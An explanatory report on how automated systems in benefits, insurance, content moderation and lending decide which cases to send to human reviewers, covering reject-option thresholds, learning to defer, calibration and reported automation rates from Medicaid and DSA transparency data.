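# What Automated Case-Processing Systems Show About Escalating Exceptions to People

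## What does it mean for an automated system to send a case to a person?

Benefit agencies, insurers, social media platforms and lenders all have more cases than their staff could read, so they let software decide the ordinary ones. A case here is one matter that needs a decision, such as a benefit claim, an insurance claim, a reported post or a loan application. Straight-through processing means that software decides a case without any person taking part. IBM's *What is straight-through processing?* defines the straight-through processing rate as the percentage of transactions that go through automatically. The system escalates the other cases, which means it hands them to a person to decide. The escalation rate is the share of all cases that it escalates. Designers of AI agents, which carry out a task by taking a series of actions, often with software tools, now have to make a similar decision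 about when the agent should act and when it should stop and ask.

Consumer lending in Germany is a useful first example because researchers have traced the process step by step. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs it from a roundtable with 13 experts, followed by 13 interviews with 19 experts. Ten of the 19 worked for lenders, in jobs from management to auditing and IT. The others included debt counsellors, lawyers, financial researchers and people from the financial regulator. The study is a good guide to how the process is meant to run and how staff talk about it, but not to how often anything happens. In their German practice report, *Human in the Loop im Feld Kreditvergabe* (2025), the researchers caution that they saw only a small part of the industry and that other lenders may work differently.

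### One loan application

Suppose someone applies for a loan, online or at a branch. The bank's software calculates an internal rating from the bank's records of the applicant's income, spending and account history. It also obtains a credit score from an outside agency, in Germany usually Schufa. That score reflects factors such as missed payments, credit cards and current loans. The software uses the rating and the score to produce a recommendation, which it shows as a traffic light.

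A green rating means front-desk staff should generally approve the loan, and a red rating means they should reject it. A yellow rating means the rules have produced no clear recommendation, and the application goes to a risk analyst. The front-desk employee can attach a non-binding opinion. The analyst sees the automated rating and everything else the bank has on the customer, and decides largely independently of the software. Analysts usually make one or two such decisions a day, which leaves time to check whether the information is plausible.

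The software behind the light follows rules that the bank's management sets. Interviewees said it uses no machine learning. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a summary from HIIG, the Berlin internet research institute where the team works, also describes rigid if-then systems as the norm. Some of the staff who used the system every day called it AI, though managers explained that it was not.

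In terms that fit all four sectors, the yellow light is an escalation and the risk analyst is the reviewer. Elsewhere the reviewer may be a caseworker, an adjuster or a moderator. The green light is harder to label because an employee may be sitting with the customer. But Züger and colleagues found that front-desk staff have in effect no discretion when the light is clearly green or clearly red. Staff can look up the score behind the light, though the system doesn't display it unprompted and they seldom do. It seems fair to say that a green-light application has gone straight through, even if a person tells the customer the result (European data protection law has its own test for this).

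An override is a reviewer's decision that departs from the machine's recommendation. One expert in credit risk said overrides can go in both directions. An analyst may approve a loan despite a poor rating, after finding reasons that put the rating in perspective, or turn down a customer with a good rating. Strictly speaking, an analyst cannot override a yellow light, because a yellow light carries no recommendation, but can still depart from the rating behind it. Anyone counting overrides therefore has to decide whether to compare the analyst's decision with the light or with the rating.

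Every system that escalates cases has a holding rule, written or not, that determines what happens while a case waits for a person. The loan applicant gets no money until the analyst decides, so waiting mostly hurts the applicant. The holding rule can also change while the software stays the same. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses machine learning to pick out suspicious claims for Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for people of working age. It used to suspend every flagged claim until officials had looked into it, but it had stopped by May 2024, according to the BBC's *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out*. A senior official told a committee of MPs that the department made the change after feedback from claimants and elected representatives, and that it now suspended a claim only if the claimant failed to answer investigators.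 For an honest claimant whose claim is flagged, that change may matter more than any improvement in the model.

### The man with no income

A business customer adviser at a German bank told the researchers about a couple who wanted credit. The man was close to retirement and had accepted a severance offer from his employer. His pension would start in exactly ten months, and the severance pay was enough to cover the gap. A person would find this case easy, but the rating system had no way to take in these circumstances. It treated the man as having no income, and the adviser said the result would always be negative unless somebody brought the circumstances in another way.

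*Exceptions and Exception Handling in Computerized Information Processes* (Strong and Miller, 1995) defines an exception as a case that a computer system cannot process correctly unless someone intervenes by hand. The term is intentionally broader than "error" and covers wrong or missing information, requests to depart from standard procedure, and situations the system was not designed to handle. The severance case is an exception in this sense because the system produced a wrong answer, even though the data were accurate and the rules ran as written.

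Under this definition, a case can be an exception even if the system doesn't register it as one. The man on severance pay gets a red light, which doesn't prompt the software to pass his case to a person. Some exceptions therefore never reach a person, and some cases that do reach a person aren't exceptions, because the software could have decided them well.

Züger and colleagues use the severance case to argue for adding a role to the list of those people play in automated systems. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof and two co-authors listed nine such roles in 2023, including correcting the machine's mistakes and taking over when the machine fails, which they called resilience. The adviser's work fits neither of these two very well. Züger and colleagues call it the "special case handling role", in which a person recognises that a case lies outside the paths the software can follow and arranges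 for someone to handle it differently. They also extend the resilience role to cover the yellow light, where the system hands over a decision although nothing has broken down.

The special case role requires both the ability to recognise an exception and a mandate to act on it, and the mandate is easy to overlook. Strong and Miller mention engineers at one company who had learned to enter "incorrect" parameters to get correct results from the computer. Those engineers could recognise an exception, but they had to handle it covertly. At the German banks, the employer allows staff to depart from the automated process. Another couple, on parental leave, wanted a mortgage that their adviser had never expected to arrange, but a caseworker found their situation understandable and said to process the application manually.

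If staff skip the automated assessment, their decision may not show up as an override, because the software has made no recommendation for them to depart from.

The same freedom can work against customers. The adviser described putting forward an applicant who looked sound, only for a colleague in the credit department to object that the bank had once had a default in that industry. The adviser said a machine would not have reacted that way, and thought this could be an advantage or a drawback.

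### Four routes to a reviewer

One way for a case to reach a person is the yellow light, which means that the software's own result is unclear. In a rule-based system, that means only that the rules lead to neither a yes nor a no. A machine-learning system can instead compare its estimated accuracy on a case with a threshold that somebody has to choose, and escalate the case if the estimate is below it.

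A fixed rule can also require review, however clear the result. Bank insiders told Züger and colleagues that loans above about one million euros, a common risk limit in the industry, involve more people. Insurers draw similar lines by type of claim. The claims administrator Gallagher Bassett suggests straight-through processing for windshield repairs and towing, and keeps people on claims that involve serious injury. StateScoop, a news site on government technology, reports that renewals with "failure codes" go to manual review in Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. Rules like these are easy to state and check, and they catch the kinds of case that somebody thought of in advance.

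In the British benefit system, a fixed rule, rather than doubt, can send a case to a person. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an official record from December 2025, describes a model that estimates the probability that a request for an advance payment is fraudulent. High-risk requests go to an employee, who approves or declines them. Even a request rated almost certainly fraudulent would go to a person, because the department does not let the model refuse anyone. At the German bank, an equally clear red goes to nobody. The department also sends employees some randomly chosen requests as a control group to compare the model with. The employee sees no risk rating and does not learn that a model made the referral.

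Both of these routes run without anyone noticing anything about the individual case. The other two depend on somebody noticing.

Staff may notice a problem, as the adviser did with the severance pay. But an employee has to be present and hear the relevant fact, which may come up in conversation at a branch. One banking expert complained that online application forms have no free-text field, so customers whose situation doesn't fit the boxes have nowhere to explain it. Züger and colleagues worry that further automation would leave applicants as the only people who enter information into the process, responsible for getting it right and with nobody to ask.

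Last, the affected person can complain. At the German banks, someone at a higher level will review a red light if the customer expressly asks, or if front-desk staff have spotted an exception. To ask, the customer has to suspect that the rejection was a mistake and know that a second look is possible. The banking experts thought that consumers understood too little about the criteria for credit decisions.

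The first two routes did not help the man on severance pay. His result was clear, and nothing in the account suggests that a rule singled out people in his position. He needed an attentive employee, or he had to protest himself.

### What is at stake in each sector

In benefits, the agency decides whether someone qualifies, for how much, and sometimes how soon. A Universal Credit advance gives a claimant money to live on before the first regular payment arrives, and the claimant repays it later. A DWP employee reviews flagged requests before any money goes out, and the department approves the rest automatically. A wrong refusal leaves someone who may be in urgent need without cash, while a wrong payment costs the public money and can also hurt the claimant, because DWP recovers overpayments as debts. In the United States, states must first try to renew a person's Medicaid coverage from data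 they already hold. The National Association of Medicaid Directors explains that they can do this through system logic, caseworker review or both. If those data are not enough, the state sends the person a form and allows a reasonable time to reply, according to CMS (2024), the federal agency in charge. The outcome then depends on the beneficiary's reply, even if a caseworker has already reviewed the case, and someone who never sees the form can lose coverage.

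Insurers decide whether they must pay a claim and how much. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Claims Adjusters, Appraisers, Examiners, and Investigators* describes how this work is divided in the United States. Adjusters inspect the damage and interview witnesses, examiners check the claim and approve or deny it, and investigators take the cases that look like fraud. In health insurance, the reviewer also judges which treatments are medically necessary, so a wrong denial can deprive a patient of care as well as money. If the company pays too much, it bears the loss. Reviewers here are not neutral. The bureau describes the goal of an insurer's adjuster as saving the company as much money as possible, and some claimants hire a public adjuster, who takes a percentage of the settlement, to seek a larger payment.

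A platform that moderates content decides whether a post stays up, comes down or reaches fewer people. Moderators review the cases sent to a person, and policy specialists handle the hard questions. *Better Together* (Stenzel and Kettemann, 2026) describes the outcome as a joint product of people and machines. If the platform wrongly removes a post, its author is silenced and may lose income. Wrongly leaving a post up can harm people who don't even have an account. HIIG gives the example of the Rohingya, a persecuted Muslim minority in Myanmar. In 2017, content against them spread on Facebook and contributed to violence and displacement. HIIG also cites the Ethiopian professor Meareg Amare, who was repeatedly targeted with hate speech and disinformation before he was murdered in 2021. The holding rule is unusually important in this sector because a post that stays up during review can do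 all its harm before anyone looks at it.

Lenders decide whether to grant a loan and on what terms. In Germany, the reviewers are risk analysts, along with front-desk staff who spot special cases. The Bureau of Labor Statistics describes a different practice in the United States, where most firms use underwriting software to produce a recommendation, and loan officers review it and make the final decision. A bad approval costs the lender money and can ruin the borrower. One debt counsellor recalled a bank employee who told a client, against the bank's interest, to get advice on filing for insolvency. A bad refusal leaves the applicant without the house or the car. The bank is unlikely to find out about the mistake because, as Züger and colleagues point out, a lender can check for defaults only among the loans it made.

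## How does a system choose which cases to send?

A system needs a way to choose which cases to escalate when no employee or customer flags them. The simplest is a fixed rule, such as requiring a person to review any case above a set amount. Many systems instead use a model to score each case and escalate those with scores in the middle. A newer method, learned deferral, trains a model to predict when a person would do better than the software.

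### Fixed rules

A fixed rule sends a case to a person when, for example, a payslip is missing, the loan is above a million euros or the file carries a risk flag. It needs no estimate of how likely the software is to be right. ServiceNow's *Invoice rejection modes* (2026) describes such rules in software that handles a company's incoming invoices. The software checks each invoice against tables of rules for different kinds of exception. A field in each table determines whether the software rejects the invoice itself or routes it to a specialist.

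Whoever fills in that field decides how the system handles every future invoice with the same problem, regardless of what else is in the file. A loan of 1.1 million euros goes to a person for review even if the customer has repaid five such loans, while a doubtful loan of 900,000 euros may not.

A system can also apply a fixed rule to a model's score, as with DWP's benefit advances, where employees see mostly the cases scored as high-risk.

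### The middle band

A system can use two cut-offs to choose which cases to send to a person. Suppose a model estimates the probability that each loan applicant will repay. The software approves applicants above the upper cut-off, refuses those below the lower one, and sends the cases in between to a person. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) points out that a developer can add the two cut-offs to an existing model, which is probably one reason the method is popular. According to *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024), platforms typically moderate content this way, removing posts with high estimated harm, keeping those with low estimated harm, and having people review the middle.

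Some systems set the limit on a measure of uncertainty instead. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) uses entropy, which is zero when the score is 0 or 1 and highest at 0.5. A limit on entropy produces the same kind of band, centred on 0.5.

In 1957, C. K. Chow worked on the question of when a pattern recognition system should decline to answer. Chow returned to it in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), which gives the best rule for declining and relates the rate of errors to the rate of refusals. Engineers call this the "reject option". The name is confusing in a report about loans and benefits, because it means that the system declines to decide a case, not that it rejects the applicant.

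Chow's rule assigns a penalty of 1 to an error and a smaller constant penalty, c, to declining. The system should answer only if its estimated probability of being correct is at least 1 − c. For a yes-or-no question, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) expresses this as a band of scores from c to 1 − c in which the system declines. If c is 0.2, the system declines when the score is between 0.2 and 0.8. Any score above 0.8, whether 0.88 or 0.96, leads to the same answer.

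A band doesn't catch every kind of doubtful case. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, separates ambiguity from novelty. A case is ambiguous if similar cases in the data have turned out both ways, or if the model is too simple for the pattern. More data of the same sort may not resolve either kind of ambiguity. A novel case is unlike anything in the training data, perhaps because the world has changed, a sensor has broken or somebody has built the case to mislead the model. The model may still give a novel case a score near 0 or 1, well outside the band. To catch such cases, a designer can add a separate filter that runs before the model and checks only how closely each case resembles the training data.

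### What a wrong decision costs

Someone still has to set the threshold. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) sets out the basic cost rule and uses it to test language models. Let p be the probability that the automated decision is right. A review costs c_l in labour, a wrong automated decision costs c_w, and a correct one costs nothing.

If the system escalates, the organisation pays c_l whatever the truth turns out to be. If the system acts, the organisation pays c_w with probability 1 − p, which comes to (1 − p) × c_w on average. Escalating is therefore cheaper when

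c_l < (1 − p) × c_w

Dividing both sides by c_w and rearranging gives

p < 1 − c_l/c_w

Suppose a review takes €10 of an employee's time and a wrong decision costs €40. If the software has a 90% chance of being right, acting without a review costs €4 on average, which is less than the review. At 60%, acting costs €16 on average, so the review is worth paying for. The two options cost the same at 75%, which is 1 − 10/40. So when an error costs four times as much as a review, the system should escalate any case on which it is less than 75% likely to be right. In a yes-or-no decision, those are the cases with scores between 0.25 and 0.75.

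The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. An error that costs 20 times as much as a review raises the threshold to 95%, and one that costs 100 times as much raises it to 99%. This suggests a reason for the fixed rule on large loans. A mistake on a bigger loan costs more, while the analyst's time probably costs only a little more, so at some amount the threshold rises above any accuracy the software can reach. If an error costs no more than twice as much as a review, a yes-or-no system should never escalate, because the more likely answer is right at least half the time.

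The band can be asymmetrical. Suppose a wrong approval costs the lender €200, a wrong refusal costs €40 and a review still costs €10. The software should then approve only above 0.95 and refuse only below 0.25. As the cost of a wrong refusal rises, the lower edge moves towards zero. DWP's ban on automated refusals corresponds to treating that cost as infinite.

The formula doesn't specify whose losses to count. A lender that counts only its own will give little weight to wrong refusals, since the customer bears most of the harm. Following the formula will then lead it to refuse more people automatically.

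Some organisations may be unable or unwilling to estimate the cost of an error. They can instead decide what share of cases they are prepared to review and set the threshold to match. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes this as a related approach called selective classification. Any threshold still implies a ratio between the cost of an error and the cost of a review, even if nobody has calculated it.

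### Learning when a person would do better

Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every escalation. Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri kept the uniform penalty in *Learning with Rejection* (2016), but they trained two functions together, one to make predictions and one to decide when to withhold them. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits them with pioneering this approach.

Madras and colleagues then argued that whether to escalate should depend on the reviewer's strengths and weaknesses as well as the model's confidence, and they called their method learning to defer. Their example is a model that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, and does badly on tumours without pigment. Chow's rule would send those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at spotting them, it may be better to keep the model's uncertain answer. The system should escalate more often for illnesses the doctor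 knows well than its own uncertainty would suggest.

They also proved that the older approach is a special case of theirs in which the reviewer's expected loss is the same on every case, as it would be if the reviewer never made a mistake. They simulated three decision-makers: an accurate one with extra information, a strongly biased one, and one whose accuracy varied between groups of people. Learning to defer could make the combined system more accurate and less biased. They used partly artificial data because records of real decisions were hard to obtain. The results therefore show that the method can exploit patterns in a reviewer's performance, but not how common or stable those patterns are among real caseworkers.

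Mozannar and Sontag worked out the best policy for the simplest version of the problem, where all errors count equally and a review carries no penalty of its own. The system should escalate whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. A fixed threshold on the model's confidence can do the opposite. Suppose a system escalates loan applications whenever the model is less than 75% likely to be right. It would send the analyst an application on which the model has a 70% chance of being right and the analyst has a 65% chance. It would also leave the software to decide an application on which the model is 90% likely to be right and the analyst 97%.

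One training method gives a classifier a "defer" output in addition to its usual output for each possible answer. Training rewards the model for giving a high score to the true answer and, on examples where the expert was right, for also giving a high score to "defer". In use, the system escalates a case if "defer" gets the highest score. The developer needs a sample of past cases with both the expert's decision and the true answer.

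It would be simpler to train the model as usual, estimate the expert's accuracy separately and compare the two, but Mozannar and Sontag show that this can go wrong when the model is too simple to fit all the data. In their toy example, the expert classifies the larger of two groups perfectly, and the model can draw only a straight line. A model trained alone is fitted to both groups and probably separates neither. A model trained together with the deferral rule can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one. Mozannar and Sontag tested joint training on photographs, offensive language and chest X-rays, with some synthetic experts and some human ones.

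The main practical obstacle to learning to defer is the data it requires. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, note that it often needs a human prediction for every case, or a record of the truth that doesn't come from the same humans, and that organisations often have neither. Lenders would find this especially difficult because they see defaults only among the loans they made. Once software decides most cases, people also make few new decisions on those cases for the system to learn from.

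### When 90% means 70%

The cost rule requires the true probability that a decision is right, but the software has only an estimate. Calibration is how closely such estimates match the true probabilities. A well-calibrated system is right in about 90% of the cases where it estimates a 90% chance of being right.

A system might report 90% confidence on each of 1,000 cases but get only 70% of them right. If a review costs €10 and an error costs €40, the threshold is 75%, so under the rule the system decides all 1,000 cases itself. Based on its reported confidence, the errors should cost €4,000. It actually makes 300 errors, which cost €12,000, while reviewing every case would have cost €10,000.

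The loss grows as errors become more expensive. If a wrong decision costs €80, the threshold rises to 87.5%. That is still below the reported 90%, so the system continues to decide every case itself. Its errors now cost €24,000, while reviews would cost the same €10,000 as before.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove a general version of this for a system that misstates its accuracy by the same amount on every case. If the system overstates its accuracy by 20 percentage points, a 75% threshold works like a 55% one. If it understates its accuracy by 20 points, the same threshold works like a 95% one, and people receive a lot of work that the software could have done. Either way, the expected cost rises with the size of the bias.

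A bad estimate is harmless, though, if it leaves the case on the correct side of the threshold. If an error costs 20 times as much as a review, the threshold is 95%, and even the overconfident system, which estimates 90%, sends the case to a person. So an organisation should check calibration most carefully near the threshold it uses.

Researchers noticed long ago that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows this, proposes a different threshold for each class of answer, and reports better results on remote-sensing images.

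A system can also be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated for some of the people it judges. For example, it might report 90% confidence in each of its decisions on 1,000 applicants, but decide correctly for 92% of the 900 who belong to a well-documented group and 72% of the 100 who don't. Its overall accuracy is then 90%, which matches its reported confidence. If cases below 75% are supposed to go to a person, all 100 applicants in the smaller group should be sent, but the system sends none of them.

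The opposite problem can also occur. Sargeant and colleagues argue that under-represented borrowers often have thinner or noisier credit histories, so a band is likely to send more of them to manual review, where they wait longer and depend more on which loan officer they get. Some of the uncertainty about these borrowers is real, but some may come from a modelling fault the lender could fix. The case study uses a hypothetical credit model, so it shows how a neutral threshold could have this effect but doesn't measure how often it does. Sargeant and colleagues also observe that developers rarely check calibration even for the population as a whole.

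### Borderline cases and useful reviews

Even with perfect calibration, reviewing the most uncertain cases doesn't always do the most good. Lykouris and Weng make this point with a model of content moderation. The software can detect a post's type (features such as whether it contains a sensitive word) but not how harmful the individual post is. If harm followed a normal distribution and varied equally within every type, it would make sense to review borderline types, whose average harm is close to zero. If harm varies more within some types than others, a type that is clearly harmless on average may deserve more attention than a borderline one.

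A made-up example shows why. Each post has a harm score, which is negative if the post does more good than harm. In type A, say mild insults, half the posts score +1 and half score −1. The average is zero, so the type is as borderline as possible. Whether the platform keeps or removes all of them, it loses an average of 0.5 per post compared with getting each one right.

Suppose type B consists of posts with a phrase that is usually slang but occasionally a real threat, and 90% score −5 while 10% score +25. The average is −2, so without review the platform should keep them all, and it will be right nine times out of ten. But leaving the threats up causes an average loss of 2.5 per type B post, five times the loss on type A.

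If a review counts as a loss of 1 on the same scale, the platform should review every post of type B and none of type A. A band around the average score would tend to select type A posts and miss type B.

This is still the cost rule, which weighs the expected loss from acting against the cost of review. But a single threshold for all cases works only if errors cause about the same loss everywhere. Lykouris and Weng also multiply the loss by how long a post will remain in circulation, so a post that will circulate longer gains more from an early review. Their results come from mathematical proofs and simulations, but the same arithmetic would apply just as well to a benefit claim where a rare mistake leaves someone without money for food.

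A review can also be useful because the software learns from it. The platform gets a human label only for the posts it escalates, and Lykouris and Weng cite Meta as saying that it uses every reviewer's decision to train its technology. If the software never escalates a certain type of post, it may never detect an error in its estimate for that type. Their algorithm therefore admits some posts mainly to get a label, but allows only one of these in the queue at a time so that they don't use up the reviewers' capacity. DWP's random control group also gives the department human decisions on requests that its model didn't pick out.

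### A reviewer who is right and available

The basic rule's only penalty for escalating a case is c_l, so it assumes that the reviewer always decides correctly. Lykouris and Weng make this assumption explicitly, with reviewers who see a post's true harm. Sargeant and colleagues consider it often unwarranted to assume that unaided human judgment is better where the model is uncertain. In lending, they point out, the loan officer can't see into the future either. The officer may still have relevant information that the model lacks, such as the severance pay of the man with no income, but that advantage varies from case to case. Work on learning to defer drops the assumption that the reviewer is always right. For example, *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) makes the penalty for escalation depend on the reviewer's errors as well as a fixed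 penalty for consulting the reviewer.

The rule also assumes that the reviewer is free to take the case immediately. It treats each case separately, as if the hundredth escalation of the morning adds no more burden than the first. Learned deferral doesn't necessarily fix this. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) criticises earlier methods that choose among several experts for ignoring how much work those experts can handle, and Leitão and colleagues make a similar complaint about the field. Lykouris and Weng, whose rule accounts for the queue, cite Facebook's figures for the spring of 2023: 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. That is four million posts a month for each reviewer, so escalating only one post in a thousand would still send each reviewer 4,000 a month.

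## How many cases reach a person?

Most of the usable figures come from two sources. American states have to report their Medicaid renewals to CMS every month, and large platforms have to publish moderation data under the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA).

States can renew Medicaid coverage using data they already hold, which officials call an ex parte renewal. CMS's *May 2026* snapshot covers Medicaid and CHIP, a related programme mainly for children. Of the 5.7 million people due for renewal that month, states renewed 48% ex parte and 20% using a form. They ended coverage for 19%, and the other 13% were still waiting at the end of the month. KFF's *Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility, Enrollment, and Renewal Policies*, a 2025 survey of state officials, gives some detail on how much of this work software does.

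Under the DSA, platforms send a public database a record of each moderation action that affects a user, and publish reports with totals. The reports for the second half of 2025 were the first to use a common template. The European Commission promised in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) that the new format would make it easy to compare the volume of decisions across platforms. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) checked the reports of eight platforms against 630 million database records and found many contradictions.

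According to Social Media Today's coverage of TikTok's report, TikTok removed about 112 million pieces of content in the EU, and its automated systems handled 93.8% of violating content without human review. Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* gives the company's worldwide figures for videos.

| Sector | System and period | Reported rate | Share of what | Source |
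|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | US Medicaid and CHIP renewals, May 2026 | 48% renewed from existing data (7% to 82% by state) | 5.7 million people due for renewal | CMS, official |
| Benefits | US Medicaid and CHIP applications, 2025 | Half or more automated in only a quarter of states | States, not applicants | KFF, survey |
| Platforms | TikTok, EU, second half of 2025 | 91% fully automated | About 169 million database records | Trujillo and colleagues |
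| Platforms | TikTok, EU, second half of 2025 | 93.8% automated | Violating content | Company claim, via Social Media Today |
| Platforms | TikTok, worldwide, last quarter of 2025 | 87% automated | 175.3 million removed videos | Company claim, via Business Cafe |
| Platforms | Facebook and Instagram, EU, second half of 2025 | 0% fully automated | About 237 million database records | Trujillo and colleagues |
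| Platforms | X, EU, second half of 2025 | Almost 0% automated | About 218,000 database records | Trujillo and colleagues |

The table has no rows for European benefit agencies, insurers or lenders, for which comparable figures are harder to find. The German bank study described earlier reports only that each risk analyst made one or two decisions a day. Calculating a rate from that would also require the number of analysts and applications at the banks.

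### What the percentages count

The 93.8% does appear in TikTok's report, but Trujillo and colleagues list it as "recall", next to a "precision" of 97.6%. Recall is the share of all violations that a classifier catches, and precision is the share of the items it flags that are violations. The press wording is a reasonable paraphrase of recall, but it suggests that a person handled the other 6.2%, which are the violations the software missed. Some of them may have reached a moderator after a user complained, and others may have reached nobody. The database figure of 91% is a better measure of the share of moderation actions that software took alone.

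The total of 112 million is also hard to compare with earlier ones. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) gives about 27.8 million removals for the first half of the same year. According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, the later total includes comments for the first time. That probably accounts for much of the increase. Comments are short and plentiful, so adding them could raise the automated share even if TikTok handled every video as before.

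A share of removals is also very different from a share of posts. Worldwide, TikTok's software took down 152.6 million of the 175.3 million videos removed in the last quarter of 2025. The other 22.7 million, or 13%, presumably involved a person. But TikTok removed about 0.5% of uploads, so those 22.7 million were less than 0.07% of uploads. Neither percentage is an escalation rate, because removal counts exclude the videos that moderators reviewed and left up.

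Error rates have the same problem. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter. If the total was 200 billion, there could have been just under 200 million wrongful removals. The share of removals that were wrong would be a better measure of the removal system.

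Platforms also differ on what counts as human involvement. Facebook and Instagram labelled no database records as fully automated, although Meta's DSA reports describe extensive automated moderation. Pinterest labelled 99% of its records as partially automated, but reported elsewhere that it handles a very high share by solely automated means. The label "partially automated" could cover both a moderator who thinks about a post for ten minutes and one who accepts the software's suggestion with a click.

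X marked nearly all its records as involving no automation, yet in nearly every case it acted on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. The database also covers only a small part of what X does. It includes none of the 20.9 million actions that X reports taking on its own initiative. So the zeros in the table are very weak evidence that people make the decisions at X or Meta.

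Lenders' escalation rates could be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose a German bank gets 1,000 loan applications, and the software rates 700 green, 200 red and 100 yellow. If only the risk analyst who handles the yellow applications counts as a reviewer, the escalation rate is 10%. If the front-desk employee who reads out the green or red result counts too, the rate is 100% for applications made at a branch. An American lender whose loan officers sign off on every recommendation could also report 100%, even if they never disagree with the software.

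In insurance, a company-wide escalation rate would depend heavily on the mix of claims. An insurer that automates windshield repairs and has people handle serious injuries will report a lower rate after a hailstorm, because most of the extra claims never reach a person.

Some of the 48% of Medicaid renewals completed ex parte did reach a person. KFF explains that workers check the data sources by hand for some ex parte renewals. In 29 states, software processes more than half of ex parte renewals.

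But the cases of many people who were not renewed ex parte may never have reached a person. In May 2026, 15% of those due for renewal lost coverage for procedural reasons, meaning they did not complete the process, not that the state found them ineligible. In 44 states, the system closes a case by itself if no renewal information has arrived by the deadline or shortly after, according to the 2026 edition of the survey, Brooks, Tolbert and colleagues' *Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility, Enrollment, and Renewal Policies* (2026).

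Together, the two give a wide range for the share of cases settled without a person. That share was 63% if software handled every ex parte renewal and every procedural closure. It was 24% if workers checked half of the ex parte renewals, closed all the procedural cases by hand, and handled every form. Both shares are compatible with the official 48%.

### What moves a rate besides difficulty

In April 2023, states began checking everyone's eligibility again after a pandemic pause of more than three years. The national ex parte rate rose from about 30% at the start of that process to over 55% by the end. The National Association of Medicaid Directors attributes the rise to investment in data connections and automation, and people's circumstances probably didn't become that much simpler. The rate has since fallen a little, to 50% in CMS's *August 2025* snapshot and 48% the following May.

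Policy also affects how much evidence is enough. According to Brooks and colleagues, half of states have chosen to renew people who report no income if the data sources show none either. Fifteen states renew people who report an income below the federal poverty level as long as no data contradict them. A person with the same records might therefore be renewed automatically in one state and sent a form in another.

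Staff time also affects how many cases reach a person, though less obviously. StateScoop's *States are racing to update their 'ex parte' Medicaid systems* reports an estimate by Code for America, a nonprofit that works on government technology, that Minnesota's caseworkers spent an average of 70 minutes on each renewal. Changes including semi-automated case selection and automated notices cut that to 11 minutes. Under the cost rule from the previous section, shorter reviews should lead an agency to escalate more cases. If a wrong decision costs as much as 280 minutes of staff time, cutting review time from 70 minutes to 11 raises the threshold from 75% to 96%. An agency with a fixed savings target might keep the saved time instead of reviewing more cases.

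The workload can also grow while the rate stays stable. From January 2027, states must process renewals for adults covered by the Medicaid expansion every six months instead of every twelve, and many of those adults will have to meet work requirements. Even if the ex parte rate for this group stayed the same, the number of renewals not completed ex parte would roughly double.

Meta is the clearest example of a company changing its filters' confidence cut-off. On January 7, 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would tune its filters "to require much higher confidence before taking down content". Kayyali (2025) quotes the announcement in *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* and notes that platforms have used two cut-offs to filter hate speech, sending content that scores between them to reviewers.

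In that design, raising the score required for removal should send more posts to people. Suppose a platform has people review posts that score between 0.6 and 0.9 and automatically removes anything above that. If it raises the upper cut-off to 0.97, posts scoring 0.95 go to a reviewer. But the platform could instead leave those posts up, or raise the lower cut-off too, so that fewer low-scoring posts go to review.

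Meta also made a second change that works in the opposite direction. Instead of scanning for every kind of violation, it focused its filters on illegal and severe ones, and it would wait for somebody to report a post before acting on lesser violations. A mild insult that nobody reports then reaches neither the filter nor a reviewer, however doubtful the case is. Zuckerberg's announcement alone therefore doesn't show whether the escalation rate went up or down.

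In March 2026, Meta (2026) confirmed that it had narrowed its proactive enforcement in this way. It also announced that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI systems for enforcement and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) adds that the new tools use large language models and that the contractors include Accenture. The AI will take over repetitive reviews of graphic content, as well as areas such as drug sales and scams, where offenders keep changing tactics. People will still play a key role in the highest-risk decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

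This criterion differs from the one Meta described less than two years earlier. According to Meta's *How review teams work* (2024), a post went to reviewers if the technology missed something or needed more input, for instance because it could not determine whether a remark between two people was bullying. The 2026 plan gives more weight to the stakes. An uncertain, low-stakes case may therefore stop reaching a person even though the software's confidence has not increased.

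Meta says the shift improves accuracy and that it will deploy each system only once it consistently outperforms current methods. In early tests, according to the company, the AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. It also recognised an account takeover from a new location, a changed password and an edited profile, each of which would look harmless to a reviewer. These are the company's own claims, but if they are true, sending fewer of these cases to people would be an improvement. Cutting back on contractors presumably saves money too, and an outsider who saw only the falling escalation rate couldn't separate the two motives.

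### What a low rate can mean

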